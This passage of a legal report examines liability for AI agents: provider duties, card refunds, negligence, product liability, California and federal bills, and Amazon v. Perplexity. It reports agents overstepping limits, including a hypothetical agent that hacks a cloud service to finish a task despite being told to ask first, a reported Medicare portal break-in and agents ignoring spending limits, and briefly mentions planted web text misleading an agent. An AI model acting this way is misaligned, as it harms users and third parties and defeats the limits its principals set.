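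| Agency law is a guide for designers (Desai and Riedl) | Train the agent to be loyal, and have it explain steps that the user can't reverse | A design fault, but not in itself a breach |
| The developer is a shadow principal (Lee) | Depends on how courts adapt the doctrine; perhaps disclose influence that works against the user | Perhaps a conflict to disclose |
| AI agents are not legal agents (Cheong and colleagues) | Tell users that it owes them no loyalty, and record when its own rules override their goals | No breach of agency law, but the user has had a warning |
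| The provider is the user's legal agent | Owe her all four duties | A breach, unless she gave informed consent |

The company would have the strictest duties under the last reading. A user who accepted terms of service stating that the company "may earn commissions" would probably not have given informed consent, because she wouldn't have been told that the partner hotel was worse and cost more. The company might have to hand over its commission. If its agent bought the $900 ticket, the company might owe her the extra $500, just as the assistant who overspent on the courier might owe $50. The Stanford proposal for a fiduciary duty would need new law, but a user could make this argument in court today. The court might well reply that she had bought software rather than hired a representative.

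## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

A user whose agent buys an unwanted $900 ticket can try to recover the money from the airline, from the bank or card company that paid, or from the agent's provider, and different rules govern each claim. A stranger whose server the agent damages has fewer options because he has no contract with any of them. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to handle these cases mostly with existing law, since an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

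| Route | What the claimant has to show | Main difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the seller | The purchase counts as the user's own act, or doesn't | The agent may have acted against instructions |
| Card and bank rules | Nobody with authority made the payment | The user gave the agent her card |
| The provider's terms | The provider broke a promise to the user | Disclaimers and caps on compensation |
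| Negligence | Someone who owed the claimant care was careless, and this caused a foreseeable loss | Many parties shape what the agent does |
| Vicarious liability | An employee or legal agent did wrong while working for the defendant | Software is not an employee |
| Product liability | A defect caused an injury or certain other damage | Lost money alone usually doesn't count |

### Contracts made by software

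The E-SIGN Act, a US federal law since 2000, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each one at the time. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, a contract can't be denied legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

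The user can't get out of the $900 purchase just by pointing out that software made it, but this condition lets her argue that the purchase isn't attributable to her because she had forbidden it. E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so a court would have to choose between treating the agent as her tool and asking whether it had actual or apparent authority.

Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets someone cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's software. The software must have given her no chance to correct the error, and she must report it promptly and not have benefited from the purchase. This rule works for a customer who types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website, but it suits AI agents badly, because the user didn't make the error herself and the airline's website probably did show a confirmation page,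 which the agent clicked through.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, summarises the Singapore court case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical failure at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Most of the judges held that the trades were binding because the firm's programmer had not known of any mistake when he wrote the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an error.

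Neither test would help with the $900 ticket, because $900 is an ordinary price for a flight and the airline would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The dissenting judge's test might help a user whose agent bought 90 seats for one traveller. The majority's test is also hard to apply to AI agents, which can do things that no programmer considered. Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* notes that courts in several countries have upheld costly contracts made by automated systems that worked as programmed, but that nobody knows whether the same principles apply to autonomous agents.

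### Refunds from banks and card companies

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a use is unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Cardholders who lend their card have trouble showing that its use was unauthorised. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a businessman let an associate charge up to $500 to his card, and the associate charged about $5,300. He had written to American Express asking it not to allow more than $1,000 in charges. An Alabama appeals court still held him responsible because he had handed over the card willingly.

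The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, also doesn't protect a customer against payments made by someone she gave her card or code to, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary on the regulation, this is true even when the person spends more than she allowed.

Both laws refer to payments by another person, and software isn't a person. A court might treat the agent as a tool, in which case the user made the payment herself, or like a human assistant to whom she gave her card. Either way, she would probably have no legal right to a refund from the card company. She would be much better protected if a thief tricked the agent into revealing her card number and then used it himself, because the thief never had her authority.

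A card company can be more generous than the law requires, and signed payment instructions might give it a reason to be. Under AP2, Google's payment protocol, the company that supplies the card credentials checks the payment against limits the user has signed. A company that agreed to make this check and failed to do it properly would be in a weaker position than American Express was after receiving a letter.

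### What the provider's terms can take away

The user's contract with the provider usually favours the provider, which wrote it. IMDA's paper, which draws on a working group of more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, gives a hypothetical example. In it, a company's terms make users responsible for whatever its agent does and warn that the agent may take unexpected actions. Software terms also often cap compensation at what the customer paid over some period. If the agent costs $20 a month and the cap is a year's fees, the user could recover at most $240 of the $500 that the agent overspent.

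The working group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the whole risk reached the user. But Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts certain disclaimers, and many other countries have similar rules for consumers. A disclaimer also can't bind someone who never agreed to it, so it may protect a provider from claims by its customer but not from claims by a stranger whose server the agent damaged.

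Businesses can negotiate better terms. Frankfurt Kurnit expects companies that buy agents to ask vendors to cover losses from unauthorised actions, while vendors will try to make human oversight a condition of the contract. An oversight requirement could shift blame to the buyer without preventing many mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a buyer that agrees to review every action may find that its staff can't do it well.

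Contracts can also reduce the cost of an agent's mistakes. In an example from the working group, a company's agent buys supplies all week and a person reviews the purchases only afterwards, so the company negotiates a right to cancel any purchase within a week. The traveller would have needed the same right from the airline, but an ordinary customer has little chance of negotiating one.

### Negligence and the agent that hacked a server

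Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable kind of loss caused by the breach. IMDA's working group applied these requirements to a hypothetical case. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. She has also told it to ask before doing anything sensitive. The cloud service that stores her card details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers suffer identity theft.

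Alice seems to have done what a careful user would do. The group suggested judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and members questioned whether such a person should have to watch an agent constantly. The company that makes the browser tool can argue that its tool worked correctly. The model developer and the company that built the agent are more plausible defendants, since they could have tested whether it followed instructions and whether it broke rules to finish a task. But the cloud service would have to prove what they should have done differently, and those two companies hold the evidence. The agent's written reasoning might help, but it isn't reliable.

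A defendant would also argue that nobody could have foreseen a personal assistant hacking a server. But the law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the way it happens. IMDA's paper gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it might not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so surprising behaviour is foreseeable. Others replied that liability requires a more specific kind of harm to be foreseeable than "something unexpected".

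The argument that hacking was unforeseeable has probably weakened since the paper came out in May 2026. In June, OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and other companies have since disclosed break-ins by their models. Each published incident makes it harder for a provider to call the next one unforeseeable, so providers have a reason not to disclose incidents unless the law requires it.

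English law may favour victims more. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on AI harms that is influential but not binding. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It thinks liability is much less likely when a bad actor misuses an AI, especially a general-purpose one.

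Courts in the US and England usually don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as a traveller's wasted fare. One exception is when someone reasonably relies on false information that was given carelessly, which is how a passenger won *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

### What Moffatt decided

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity and held that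 a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The decision applies only partly to AI agents. The chatbot gave Moffatt bad information, but he bought the ticket himself. The chatbot also spoke for the airline, whereas a traveller's agent buys on the customer's behalf. And a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Still, the reasoning would apply naturally to an airline's own agent that promised a refund or cancelled the wrong booking. The case also shows how a customer can recover a small sum without a long lawsuit, which matters when most losses are about the price of a plane ticket.

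### Employers, software and Mobley

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* explains that the doctrine doesn't transfer easily to software because it requires a human wrongdoer. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, the UK taskforce takes a similar view but adds that an employer may be vicariously liable when an employee's use of AI causes harm.

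The difference could matter to the furniture wholesaler whose agent updates customer records. If a clerk carelessly tells the agent to email every customer's debts to the whole mailing list, the wholesaler is liable for the clerk's mistake in the ordinary way. If a change in the database triggers the agent to send the same email, no employee has made a mistake that day, so a customer would have to show that the wholesaler was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Baker McKenzie is more willing to apply the US rules on principals and agents directly, in which case the permissions the wholesaler gave the agent would be important evidence.

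*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company's liability for decisions its software makes for others. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had been rejected by more than 100 employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of those employers because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

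These rulings didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. They also depend on US employment laws that expressly cover an employer's agents, so they don't create a general rule for shopping or email. The legal agent was the company Workday, not its software. The case therefore gives some support to the idea that a provider can be an agent of its customers, but Mobley was suing as a third party. A customer who wanted her own provider to repay $500 would need a different claim.

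### Defective agents in Europe and the US

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It took effect in December 2024, and member states must apply its rules from December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, placed on the EU market after that date. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

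This would help with some of the problems in Alice's case, but the directive covers only death, personal injury (including psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even partly. It also excludes purely financial loss, so a European who ended up with the $900 ticket would get nothing under the directive. Someone whose agent deleted her family photographs might have a claim. Summer Yue's lost emails would also count as damage if they were purely private, but the directive exempts free, open-source software that its makers develop outside any commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product can't rely on that exemption.

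American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent was badly designed because it didn't ask for approval before high-stakes actions, or that its maker failed to warn of known dangers. These arguments may work when an agent injures someone or destroys property, but they face the same problem in the ticket example, because US product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses.

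### California's law and the bills in Congress

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

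The law therefore changes less than it might seem to. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and the provider can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, though not that the agent did it by itself. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave unforeseeable behaviour as a reason courts might struggle with autonomous systems. The final law leaves that problem to the courts. It also applies to users, so if the cloud service sued in California, Alice and her provider could blame each other but not the agent.

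Congress has not passed a liability law for AI agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft as of December 4, 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft appears to be the legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would most help third parties such as the Philadelphia police and the cloud service in Alice's case, but would do little for the traveller, who is the agent's user.

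Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the Senate draft could replace California's rule.

### Four versions of the $900 ticket

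Suppose the user lives in the US, subscribes to a large company's agent and has let it use her credit card. The airline sold the ticket at its usual price. Assume also that she notices too late to use the free 24-hour cancellation or hold that US rules have long required airlines to offer on bookings made at least a week before departure.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
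|---|---|---|
| She gave no price limit | The user | How high a price has to be before it falls outside her request |
| The agent ignored her $400 limit | The user at first, and perhaps the provider in the end | Whether the purchase counts as hers, and whether the provider's disclaimer holds |
| A web page misled the agent | The airline if the page was its own; otherwise probably the user | How well a provider must protect agents from planted text |
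| She clicked "approve" | The user, if the screen showed the price | Whether a badly designed screen moves the loss to the provider |

A human assistant told to book a flight without a spending limit has implied authority to pay a reasonable price. If an AI agent given the same instruction pays $900, and every seat that day cost about that much, nobody did anything wrong. If the same seat was on sale elsewhere for $380, the user might have a complaint against the agent's provider, but not against the airline. She would have to show that a competent agent would have found the cheaper fare or that this one steered her away from it. There is no professional standard for how well an agent should search, and steering is hard to discover.

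**An ignored limit.** The user's claim against the provider is strongest in this case, because the chat record proves that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. She doesn't need to explain what went wrong inside the model, whereas the cloud service in Alice's case would. A California court wouldn't let the provider argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. The provider would instead rely on its terms, and $500 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The airline can probably keep the money if the agent used her account and card in the normal way, unless the airline's system had received the $400 limit.

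**A misleading page.** If the airline's own page showed $390 and the airline then charged $900, the user has a strong claim against the airline. *Moffatt* supports that claim, and consumer protection laws probably do too. If instead a stranger planted instructions on a travel blog that made the agent choose the expensive fare, the airline has done nothing wrong, and the stranger may be impossible to find. This case also doesn't fit neatly into the UK taskforce's categories, because a bad actor caused the harm through someone else's agent. A provider that knew about this kind of attack and had a working defence would struggle to justify not using it.

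If the user clicked "approve" on a screen that clearly showed $900, she authorised the purchase, and the law usually holds people to what they agree to even if they didn't read it. Approval fatigue is a weaker excuse here than it is for a programmer facing a stream of commands. She would have a better case if the screen said only "Book this flight?", because the test in *Acting with AI* is whether she had a meaningful chance to check. In an English negligence claim, a court could also reduce a careless user's compensation instead of refusing it, but she would still owe the airline.

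### Who should pay

The case for making the user pay is that she chose to delegate, benefits when the agent works and knows how much she can afford to lose. Sellers also need to rely on the orders they receive. This argument is strongest for a business that configures an agent and profits from it, and weaker for a consumer who can't see the agent's hidden instructions or test the model. Alice gave a sensible instruction, which the agent ignored. Charging her for a cloud company's losses could ruin her without making any agent safer.

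The provider can usually prevent an agent's mistakes better than the user can. It can correct a fault for millions of users at once and spread the remaining cost across their subscriptions. Some members of IMDA's working group objected that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike and give users less reason to be careful. Others replied that even a careful company released a product it knew to be unpredictable. The worry about careless users seems manageable, because users could still bear a small share of the loss. Credit card law puts nearly all the cost of theft on card companies but leaves the cardholder liable for up to $50. A similar share for users of agents would give them a reason to set a limit on what their agents can do.

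A provider knows what its model tends to do, but it can't foresee every use. A business customer, such as a hospital or a furniture wholesaler, knows what harm a mistake would cause in its own operations. That is a good reason to treat business customers differently from an individual traveller, but it doesn't justify leaving the traveller with the whole loss.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* that many laws depend on what someone intended or knew, but an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense. Users and providers could therefore escape those laws by having software do what they would otherwise do themselves. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the agent's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible, so that nobody owes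 less care because they used an AI instead of a human.

The Medicare breach shows the appeal of an objective standard. If an offence requires an intention to break in, OpenAI can say that it had none, and it makes little sense to ask what the agent intended. Under an objective standard, the question would be whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to prevent a break-in. One objection is that some laws require intent for good reasons, for instance so that fear of making an honest mistake doesn't stop people from criticising politicians. Ayres and Balkin answer that this protects human freedom, and that software has no freedom to protect. A more practical problem is that courts don't yet know what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent. The theory also doesn't settle how much the user, the model developer and the company that built the product should each pay.

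A more radical answer is to hold the agent itself liable. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud* argues that society may sometimes want this for agents that have adapted so much to their surroundings that nobody could predict their actions. The law already treats companies as persons, although they have no minds. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic person" for sophisticated robots in 2017, and the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for AI as an option in 2025.

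A company can pay damages because its owners put money into it, but an AI agent made a legal person would have no money of its own. If the law required someone to fund each agent, victims would be relying on that fund, which could exist without making the agent a person. If the law didn't require it, a provider could shift the blame to an agent that can't pay, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Legal personhood might become useful if agents ran for years with no identifiable owner. For an agent that a company sells and a customer pays for, it would mostly shield those who can pay from liability.

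Sharing or insuring the loss lets the victim be paid before anyone identifies a single culprit. IMDA's group discussed making one company pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. To keep this affordable, the law could cap the amount or limit claims to the first step in the chain, so that the cloud service in Alice's case could claim but its customers could not. That would make the cost more predictable for companies, but the people whose identities were stolen might get nothing. *Acting with AI* also argues for dividing responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. But dividing it accurately requires the same technical evidence that makes negligence claims so expensive.

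Insurance could pay quickly, before anyone decides how to divide the blame, but an insurer has to know roughly how often agents fail and what the failures cost. Reddit complaints and company disclosures can't provide that information. For losses the size of a plane ticket, a fixed refund rule would probably be more useful than a precise division of blame or a better negligence claim. If the record shows that the agent broke a stated limit, the provider would refund the difference, minus a small share borne by the user. The provider could then dispute fault with the model developer, since both can afford a dispute better than the user can.

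## Whether a user's permission lets an agent onto a website

A traveller may give her agent her password and clear instructions to buy a ticket, but the agent also needs access to the airline's website, and the airline may not want agents there. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon tried to use anti-hacking laws to keep an agent off its website. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the August 4, 2026, decision as the first by a US federal appeals court on how those laws apply to AI agents.

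The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company can also sue under the Act if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon also relied on a similar California law. Under either law, a court has to decide who accessed the computer and whether that person had permission. The trial judge and the appeals court reached opposite results largely because the appeals court decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers.

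### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, roughly the following happens:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
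3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers determine the agent's steps, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The appeals court based this account largely on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and four other organisations. EFF supported Perplexity, but the judges found the brief's description consistent with both companies' accounts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

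### Consent or choice

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. When these failed, it sued in November 2025.

Amazon argues that a shop should be able to decide whether outside software may buy from it on customers' behalf. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* explains that Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with. A browser can also identify itself, by sending websites a line of text called a user-agent string. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes the core of the dispute as Perplexity's decision not to send a string revealing that Comet's agent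 was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the agent, which is presumably why Perplexity didn't send it. Amazon also argued that Comet created security risks and made shopping on its site worse.

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the user who directs it. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and to "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

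Neither analogy fits very well. A delivery app takes orders under its own name, while a Comet user buys through her own Amazon account. But Safari, unlike Comet, doesn't choose products or send pictures of the customer's account to its developer to find out where to click. Perplexity's point about advertising is plausible, since an agent may skip the sponsored products that a person would see. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68 billion in the previous year. Amazon therefore has a strong motive to exclude agents, but that doesn't show that its security concerns are false.

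### The injunction and the stay

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which applies while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorisation after the cease-and-desist letter and had sent private user data to its own servers. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there. She still considered the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini.

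Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had let it use theirs. The court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay away. Applied to Comet, this means a customer can't give a company access to Amazon's site if Amazon has refused that company.

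Two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the injunction on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, while the court considered Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

Three judges heard the appeal in June. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

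### Why the appeals court lifted it

On August 4, the panel vacated the injunction. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, the court found that Perplexity itself didn't communicate with Amazon's servers, and it rejected the argument that Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get in. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court took to mean a person or a company. Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, it understood access as entering a computer system or part of one. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

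The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because most of that decision had concerned authorisation, not access. It also considered a case about a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, but accepted that the Assistant does more. It said there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, supported the same result. The CFAA imposes criminal as well as civil liability, and its main purpose is to prevent hacking. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

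The weakest step in this reasoning is treating the user as the only person using the tool. She says what she wants, but Perplexity's servers determine which button to press. This problem is greater under the California law, which defines access more broadly and also covers "causing" access. The court replied that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. But she and Perplexity could both have caused the access, as a customer and a taxi driver both cause a taxi to arrive at the airport.

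The court was also not persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm without an injunction. It reasoned that if the Assistant made shopping worse, customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use, and it found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

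On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place.

Amazon then returned to the district court, where it filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon says server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the judges, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depends on those details.

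### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent onto a website. *Power Ventures* remains the law in the western states, and a company that does enter a website may still need the owner's consent.

The decision was also preliminary. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They didn't consider whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss, and they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing the site. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which includes negligence.

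The location of the agent could therefore change the result.

| Agent | What connects to the shop | Has the provider "accessed" the shop's computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | A browser on the user's computer | Probably not, under the August ruling |
| OpenClaw, installed at home | The user's computer | Probably not, by the same reasoning |
| Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026 | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Undecided, and the argument that it has is stronger |

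Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents use. A customer might not notice whether a company does this, since she gives the same instruction and gets the same parcel either way. A provider could follow this advice without making its agent safer or more honest, and might even make some agents riskier by moving them onto computers that hold private files.

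### Whether the user becomes responsible

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, a shop that can't sue the provider might sue her instead. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy's article. The court wanted to protect shoppers from criminal liability, but under its theory only the user accessed the site. If Amazon's terms meant that she had no authorisation to access it with an agent, the hacking laws might apply to her instead of Perplexity.

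Prosecution of the customer seems very unlikely. She has her own account and password, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with an AI assistant. Amazon's terms of service are a more realistic risk. In a footnote, the court said its decision doesn't affect Amazon's "ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service". Amazon could enforce those terms against a customer who uses a forbidden agent, most simply by suspending her account. Goldman worries that if websites add more contractual barriers, people could break rules they have never read. He also sees the case for Amazon's position, since website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

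The ruling has less bearing on who pays for an agent's mistakes, because a decision about who enters a computer doesn't settle whether the user authorised a particular purchase once inside. An airline might quote the ruling to argue that a traveller bought the $900 ticket herself, using the agent as a tool, but it could already make that argument without the ruling. Even if the agent is her tool, its maker may still be liable, just as a car manufacturer may be liable if a driver's brakes fail.

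Goldman also points to earlier cases that are hard to reconcile. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers made the copies when they recorded programmes on a company's remote video recorder. But in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests to make blocking harder. He suggests that a provider may become legally responsible once it does enough to help its users, but the court in the Perplexity case didn't say how much is enough.

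### Shops that set their own rules

Amazon began restricting outside agents before the ruling. In November 2025, it used robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should avoid, to exclude the tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch live web pages for its users. Modern Retail (2025) reports that this tool and OpenAI's search crawler together helped answer about 50 million shopping questions a day. The file works only if the visitor obeys it, and it isn't legally binding (EMARKETER, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*).

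Amazon took a firmer approach to Muse, which can make purchases for its users. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product and, after Meta declined, began blocking Muse on September 20, 2026. Users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was relying on its contract with the customer, an argument that the Ninth Circuit had left open in its footnote.

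According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading. Meta may be right that the AI model never sees a password, but Amazon may still object to another company keeping it.

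The block also shows that a shop can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't announce itself. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also trying to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI. United Airlines has banned agents too.

The best argument for Perplexity's position is that if shops can exclude any agent they like, a customer may have to choose between doing the shopping herself and using an assistant that works for the shop. To get independent advice when she buys something, she has to be able to use her own agent on the shop's site.

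Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its demand for the power to block them. Identification could also help the customer, because an airline has no reason to ask for a signed spending limit if it thinks the agent is a person.

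## How trust in agents differs from worries about deepfakes and bots

Amazon objected to Comet partly because the software looked like a human customer. Website operators have long made the same complaint about bots, and people have a similar one about deepfaked voices and faces. The usual remedies for both are labels and proof of identity. These help less when a user worries about her own agent, because she already knows it is software.

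| | Deepfake | Bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in doubt | Whether a picture, recording or video is real | Whether a speaker or visitor is human | Whether the agent has authority for what it does, and whose interests it serves |
| Who usually suffers first | The person it imitates, or whoever believes it | The people it misleads, or the website it overloads | The user, or a third party the agent deals with |
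| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Rarely in full, since a correction doesn't reach everyone who saw the fake | Partly, since a website can delete accounts and posts but can't change the opinions they formed | Depends on the action: a user can cancel a meeting but can't unsend an email |
| Remedy that fits best | A record of the file's origin, and a label | Disclosure, and limits on what one account can do | Limits on authority, a record of what the user allowed, and someone who pays for losses |

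Deepfakes and most bots do harm by deceiving someone, but an agent can do harm even when everyone involved knows what it is. If a user sets a $400 limit and her agent buys a $900 ticket, the purchase is unauthorised even though she knows she sent software and the airline may know it too.

One system can raise worries about agents, bots and deepfakes together. Suppose an agent phones a restaurant in a natural-sounding voice to book a table. The user wonders whether it will book the right evening, while the restaurant's staff wonder whether the caller is human and whether any customer will turn up. If the agent copies the user's voice, the call is also a deepfake.

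Some deepfakes hurt people even when nobody mistakes them for real. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Labeling such an image as AI-generated wouldn't help the woman in it, because she objects to its existence. Her complaint is about permission, as in the case of the $900 ticket.

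### What the remedies for deepfakes and bots do for an agent
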